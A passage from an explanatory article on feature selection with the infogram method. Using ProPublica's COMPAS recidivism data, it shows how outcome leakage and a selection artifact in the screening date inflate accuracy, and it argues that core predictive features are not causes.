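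Mukhopadhyay applied the fair infogram to a version of these data. It selected two columns, "event" and "end", and a model using them was 93% accurate. Mukhopadhyay notes that ProPublica doesn't define the columns, and interprets "end" as the number of days until the first event or the end of the study. If so, nobody could know its value on the day of the prediction.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* doesn't name the columns either, but it describes a calculation that needs them. The journalists counted each person as at risk from the day of the score until the person committed a new offense or until April 1, 2016, whichever came first, excluding time in custody. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm* repeats this analysis and includes the code. In that code, "start", "end" and "event" together make up the outcome, and the COMPAS score is a predictor.

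*Auditing the COMPAS Score*, a worked programming exercise, prints a few rows of the file that confirm this. One defendant has an "end" of 1,174, exactly the number of days from screening to April 1, 2016. Another has an "end" of 63 and went into custody 63 days after screening. "Event" is 0 in both rows, but the target column records that the second person reoffended within two years. "Event" is therefore not an exact copy of the target, which may be why the model was 93% accurate instead of 100%.

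The "end" and "event" columns both record what happened after the prediction was due, a problem machine-learning engineers call *leakage*. An "end" above 730 with an "event" of 0 means that a person went more than two years without a recorded new offense, so the columns give the model the outcome it is supposed to predict.

The accuracy itself was a warning sign:

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
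| COMPAS score, low versus medium or high | 65% |
| Age and number of prior offenses | 67% |
| Mukhopadhyay's model on another version of the data | 72% |
| Mukhopadhyay's model with "event" and "end" | 93% |

The figures come from somewhat different samples, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain a jump of more than 20 points in such a hard prediction problem.

The fair infogram chose these columns, but the core infogram doesn't prevent the same mistake. Both methods work from the probabilities in the table, which don't show when each column was filled in. If two columns nearly determine the target, they are nearly the data core, and a good search for the core should find them. The search worked correctly, but the analyst had to know that the columns didn't belong in the table. AIF360, a software toolkit for studying fairness, avoids the problem by leaving both columns out of its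 default feature list for these data.

### A screening date that predicts reoffending

Removing everything recorded after the prediction still isn't enough. The screening date, which is in the same file, is known on the day of the score and predicts reoffending well, but it would be useless in a courtroom.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year reoffending data. ProPublica needed people it could follow for two years, which meant people screened by April 1, 2014. It applied this limit only to people who did not reoffend and kept those who did, whatever their screening date. The file therefore includes 998 people screened after the limit, all of whom reoffended. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

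From Barenstein's counts one can work out how the date compares with the COMPAS score as a predictor of the target:

| Feature | Accuracy | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score, low versus medium or high | 65.4% | 0.067 bits |
| Screened after April 1, 2014 | 68.8% | 0.179 bits |

The second row uses the rule that everyone screened after the limit will reoffend and nobody else will. By either measure, this rule, which relies on an artifact of data processing, predicts better than a commercial risk score based on a questionnaire of more than 130 questions.

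The date also adds information of its own, so it isn't an imitator of the score. Among people who reoffended, 63% of those screened before the limit had a medium or high score, compared with 62% of those screened after it, so the score is almost no help in predicting which side of the limit someone is on. Given this table, a method that looks for core features would be right to keep the date. But the rule would predict that all new defendants will reoffend, and in ProPublica's fuller data only about a third did so within two years.

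Screening date and reoffending are associated in ProPublica's file because of how people got into it. The file includes people who had an early screening date or reoffended, so anyone in it with a late date must have reoffended. The two may be unrelated in the whole population.

Some results barely change in Barenstein's corrected data, including the accuracy of the COMPAS score and ProPublica's best-known finding, that the score wrongly labeled Black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants who didn't. But the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended falls from 61% in the original file to 52% in the corrected one. Anyone who used the original figure to estimate the risk for the next defendant with such a score would overestimate it by 9 points.

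### Why a core set is not a set of causes

"Event" and "end" are consequences of what a defendant did, and the screening date is related to reoffending only because of how ProPublica built the file. None of the three causes anyone to commit a crime. Core features can fail to be causes even when the data has no flaws.

In the coin example, if the target is coin A, the features are B, C, the majority Y, and Z. An observer who knows B, C and Y can work out A whenever B and C differ, because A then decides the majority. When B and C agree, Y matches them both, and A could be heads or tails. So the three features provide half a bit of information about A, and dropping any one of them loses information. Z adds nothing, since the observer already has Y. The only data core of A is therefore {B, C, Y}.

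None of these features influences how coin A lands. Y is an effect of A. B and C are unrelated to A and belong to the core only because they help an observer interpret Y.

When a Bayesian network correctly represents causes and the data are faithful to it, the Markov boundary of a target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the coin example, the table contains no direct causes of the target, so the core consists entirely of its direct effects and their other direct causes. The probabilities alone usually don't show which of these roles each variable plays.

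If the analyst only includes features recorded before the outcome, none of them can be its effect. But an unmeasured common cause can still put a feature in the core. For example, a barometer reading comes before a storm and will probably be a core feature for predicting one if the table doesn't include air pressure, but adjusting the needle won't prevent the storm. The felt pads may be similar, with the buyer's carefulness as the unmeasured common cause.

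A real cause can also be missing from the core. If education affects repayment only by raising income, it adds nothing to the prediction once income is known. A core set would leave education out, even though improving education would improve repayment. Leaving it out is correct when deciding which columns to collect, but would mislead someone choosing a policy.

*Admissible Machine Learning* calls core features "drivers" of the response. That claim requires separate evidence, such as an experiment that changes the feature and measures the outcome, or a causal argument that accounts for how people were selected for the dataset and for their unmeasured characteristics.
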